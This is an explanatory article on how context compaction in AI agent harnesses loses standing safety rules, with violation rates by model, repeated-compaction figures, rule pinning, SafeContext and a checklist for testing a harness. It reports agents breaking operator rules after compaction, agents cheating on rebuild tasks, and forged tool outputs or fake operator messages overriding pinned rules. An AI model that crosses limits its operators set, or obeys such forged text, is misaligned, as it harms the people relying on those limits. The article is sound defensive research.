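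The average rise was 50 points for the organization's rules and 6 for the existing norms, but summaries didn't necessarily keep the norms better. A model that has lost the rule about social security numbers may still refuse to reveal one because of its training, while nothing in its training forbids a $150 purchase. A safety test that covers only well-known dangers would therefore miss most of the problem.

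With the rule in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After one compaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
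| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The study concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek misbehaved in 16 of 27 runs after compaction, compared with 10 when there was no rule. That gap could easily be due to chance.

### Evidence that the missing rule is the cause

A second model read the summaries from five of the seven models and judged whether each still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Some of these runs simulated an attack on the summary. When three judges voted on a sample of 81 compacted runs, the rates were similar (0% and 40%).

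In a test on GLM-5.1, the model broke a safety rule in 60% of runs when the summary of its history omitted the rule, and in none when the only change was to put the rule back. It also never broke the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, which suggests that length didn't cause the violations, although many real sessions are far longer.

In another test, one model wrote the summary and a different model continued the work. The test used the five organization-specific rules, with 15 runs for each pair.

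| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main test evidently came from its summaries, since it broke the rule in about half the runs when another model wrote them. The agent's caution also matters once the rule is missing. In the first row, DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs with one agent and 33% with another, which doesn't fully support the study's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. Still, developers who use a cheap model for summaries need to test their harness with that model.

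The effect of compaction also depends on where the agent receives the rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool output. It made no difference when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved word for word.

### How much depends on the summary's length

The summaries in the main test were deliberately short. As the word limit dropped from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In the sample with three judges, 22% of summaries kept the rule, so the main result is closer to the 15-word extreme than to a typical working summary.

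The samples are also small. The study's 1,323 runs are spread over seven conditions, which leaves 27 per model in each condition (nine tasks, run three times each). Gemini's 4% is a single violation, and GLM's perfect score is compatible with a true violation rate of about 10%. A larger run with five of the models found a rise of 37 points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43), so the average effect is well established for those tasks and settings, but the figures for individual models are not. GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs when LangMem, a widely available memory tool, compacted the history.

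Later studies used the summarizing instructions from real harnesses and still found large losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 rules out of three, even though the model had been told to keep any constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

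Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. The summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions on what to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The difference makes sense, because a summarizer can't describe an agent's progress without knowing what the agent is building.

In Wang and colleagues' main tests, summaries of histories about 100,000 tokens long kept only 17% of instructions on average. The instruction was in the first message, and most histories were several conversations joined together, so it may have looked like a leftover from another conversation. When histories were 10,000 tokens long, the better summarizers kept about 90% of instructions on one of the three datasets. Compacting earlier could help a rule survive each compaction, but it also means more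 compactions per session.

A lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ran 90 trials with five models, and no model proposed an unsafe action, even though the rule was missing or damaged in some trials. The requests in those trials were neutral, such as "resolve the ticket", whereas every request in *Governance Decay* called for the forbidden action. The 30% rate therefore applies to dangerous requests, which may be rare in ordinary work. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the loss of the rules can't explain why agents started cheating, because they started before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may even be less likely to include it in the summary. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

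### Repeated compaction

A long session may go through many compactions, and each one summarizes the previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a later compaction can only discard more. A lost rule comes back only if someone repeats it or the agent reads it elsewhere.

If each compaction keeps a rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, the rule survives *k* compactions with probability *p*^*k*. *Governance Decay* found that 300-word summaries kept a rule 88% of the time. At that rate, a rule has a 60% chance of surviving four compactions and a 28% chance of surviving ten. For a 95% chance of surviving ten, each compaction would have to keep the rule 99.5% of the time.

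In practice, losses seem to slow after the first compaction. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted 20 real agent configurations with Claude Code's own summarizing prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, only 10%. If the losses in each round were independent, 4% would have remained (0.53⁵). Salle and colleagues' figures imply that 69% of the rules remained after one compaction and 36% after ten, when independence would predict about 3%. A rule that survives one summary probably has a prominent place in it, or wording that a summarizer tends to copy, which makes it more likely to survive the next. The formula therefore overstates the loss if *p* comes from the first compaction alone.

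*Governance Decay* reports that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four compactions. In the main test, the violation rate was only 47% even when models never received a rule, so the repeated test probably used a riskier mix of tasks or models. Its result is therefore better evidence that repeated compaction increases violations than of how large the increase is.

### Pinning the rules

*Governance Decay* proposes rule pinning. The harness keeps the standing rules in a separate list, leaves that list out of the text to be summarized, and inserts the rules word for word after every compaction. It also checks that they are present. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

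With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in 189 runs, so the true violation rate on these tasks is probably below 2%. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious either. Three models completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted history.

The later stress tests were less favorable:

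- With the relevant rule pinned among 15 others, there were no violations.
- When a tool output falsely announced that the rule no longer applied, and the harness then summarized that output, the agent broke the rule in 2% of runs.
- When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, the agent broke the rule in 17% of runs.
- Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules lowered this to 10%.

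The last drop, from about 10 of 60 runs to 6, is small enough that the note may not have helped at all. Because the model sees only text, a forged operator update can look exactly like a real one, so the study recommends giving the operator a separate channel outside that text. This would help with harmless changes too. If pinning makes a rule hard to cancel, the harness would keep inserting the line about server B after every compaction, even once it was out of date, so someone needs to be able to edit the pinned list directly.

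Anyone who can add text to an agent's context can make a summary more likely to lose a rule. Pinning the rules protects against this because the summarizer never handles them.

#### Finding the rules to pin

A harness must identify a rule before pinning it. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness added after the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the instructions, and accuracy on two-option questions about them rose from about 54% to 93–96%. But the model reads only users' messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy file or a colleague's warning sent through a chat tool.

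Zerhoudi and colleagues sort every line of an agent's instructions and notes by type. They keep safety rules and procedures word for word, shorten beliefs and preferences, and allow records of past events to be deleted. A program then checks that every rule is still there. This method kept 96% of rules over five rounds. Most of the remaining risk is in the sorting, because a safety rule written as a fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", could be assigned the wrong type.

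#### SafeContext

SafeContext, which Santos-Grueiro developed independently, also pins rules. It sorts incoming text into rules and data, reserves part of the context for the rules, and repeats them near the final request when the context is crowded. It checks for two failures that a search for missing rules would overlook. A summary may weaken a rule, for example by turning "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" into permission to clean up when appropriate. Or the rule may survive but be attached to the wrong file or person.

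SafeContext's results were much weaker than those for rule pinning. It did slightly better than cutting off old text, but its advantage over a well-structured summary was much smaller, and the models still often failed to follow all their rules. The main tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with only 260 tokens for everything, including the rules, the tool outputs and the request. *Governance Decay* tested larger models, mostly with one short rule at a time. Pinning guarantees that the model receives the rule, and the larger models nearly always followed a rule that was in their context. Small models in a crowded context may not, so pinning may not achieve the same perfect score with every agent.

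Pinned rules can also take up more space than the harness has reserved for them. In 25 of 48 trials with too many rules, ordinary pinning let the agent continue with an incomplete set. When the harness first checked that all the applicable rules fit, it stopped the agent in those 25 cases. Stopping is inconvenient, but it alerts the team, which can then shorten the list or reserve more space.

Permanent rules can go in the system message if the harness preserves it, so pinning is mainly for rules that come up during the work, such as Yue's instruction to wait. Keeping the first few messages of a session intact also prevented all violations in *Governance Decay*, but only because the rule was always at the start. It wouldn't protect a ban that the user added later in the session.

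### Checking a harness

A team can test its own compaction in an afternoon, using a copy of the environment in which the agent can't do any damage.

1. **List the standing rules.** Include those in the instruction file, the agent's memory, the users' messages and any policy documents the agent reads. Write down the exact wording of each rule and where the agent receives it.
2. **Compact a realistic session.** Give the rules where they would normally appear, add ordinary work until the harness compacts by itself, and save the complete context that the model receives afterwards. Use the same summarizer and settings as in real use.
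3. **Look for each rule.** Mark it as intact, weakened, attached to the wrong thing or missing. A keyword search isn't enough, since "the user mentioned external emails" contains the right words but no ban.
4. **Make a request that would break the rule.** For the ban on emailing outsiders, the contract for the customer's lawyer works here too. Then make a similar request that the rule permits, such as sending the contract to a colleague.
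5. **Repeat the forbidden request in two other contexts.** Use the uncompacted history in one and the summary with the rule put back in the other.

If the agent breaks the rule only when the rule is missing from the summary, pinning it should help. If the agent still breaks the rule when its exact wording is restored, pinning won't be enough, and the team needs a permission check that blocks the email. A missing rule counts as a failure even if the agent refuses the request. In *Governance Decay*, agents without the rule still avoided the forbidden action in most runs, so a team that tested only once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

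The whole check needs repeating, because the same model can write a different summary each time. Even if a rule survives in each of 20 separate compactions, the true loss rate could be as high as 14%. Some test sessions should also go through as many compactions as the longest real sessions, with the forbidden request at the end.
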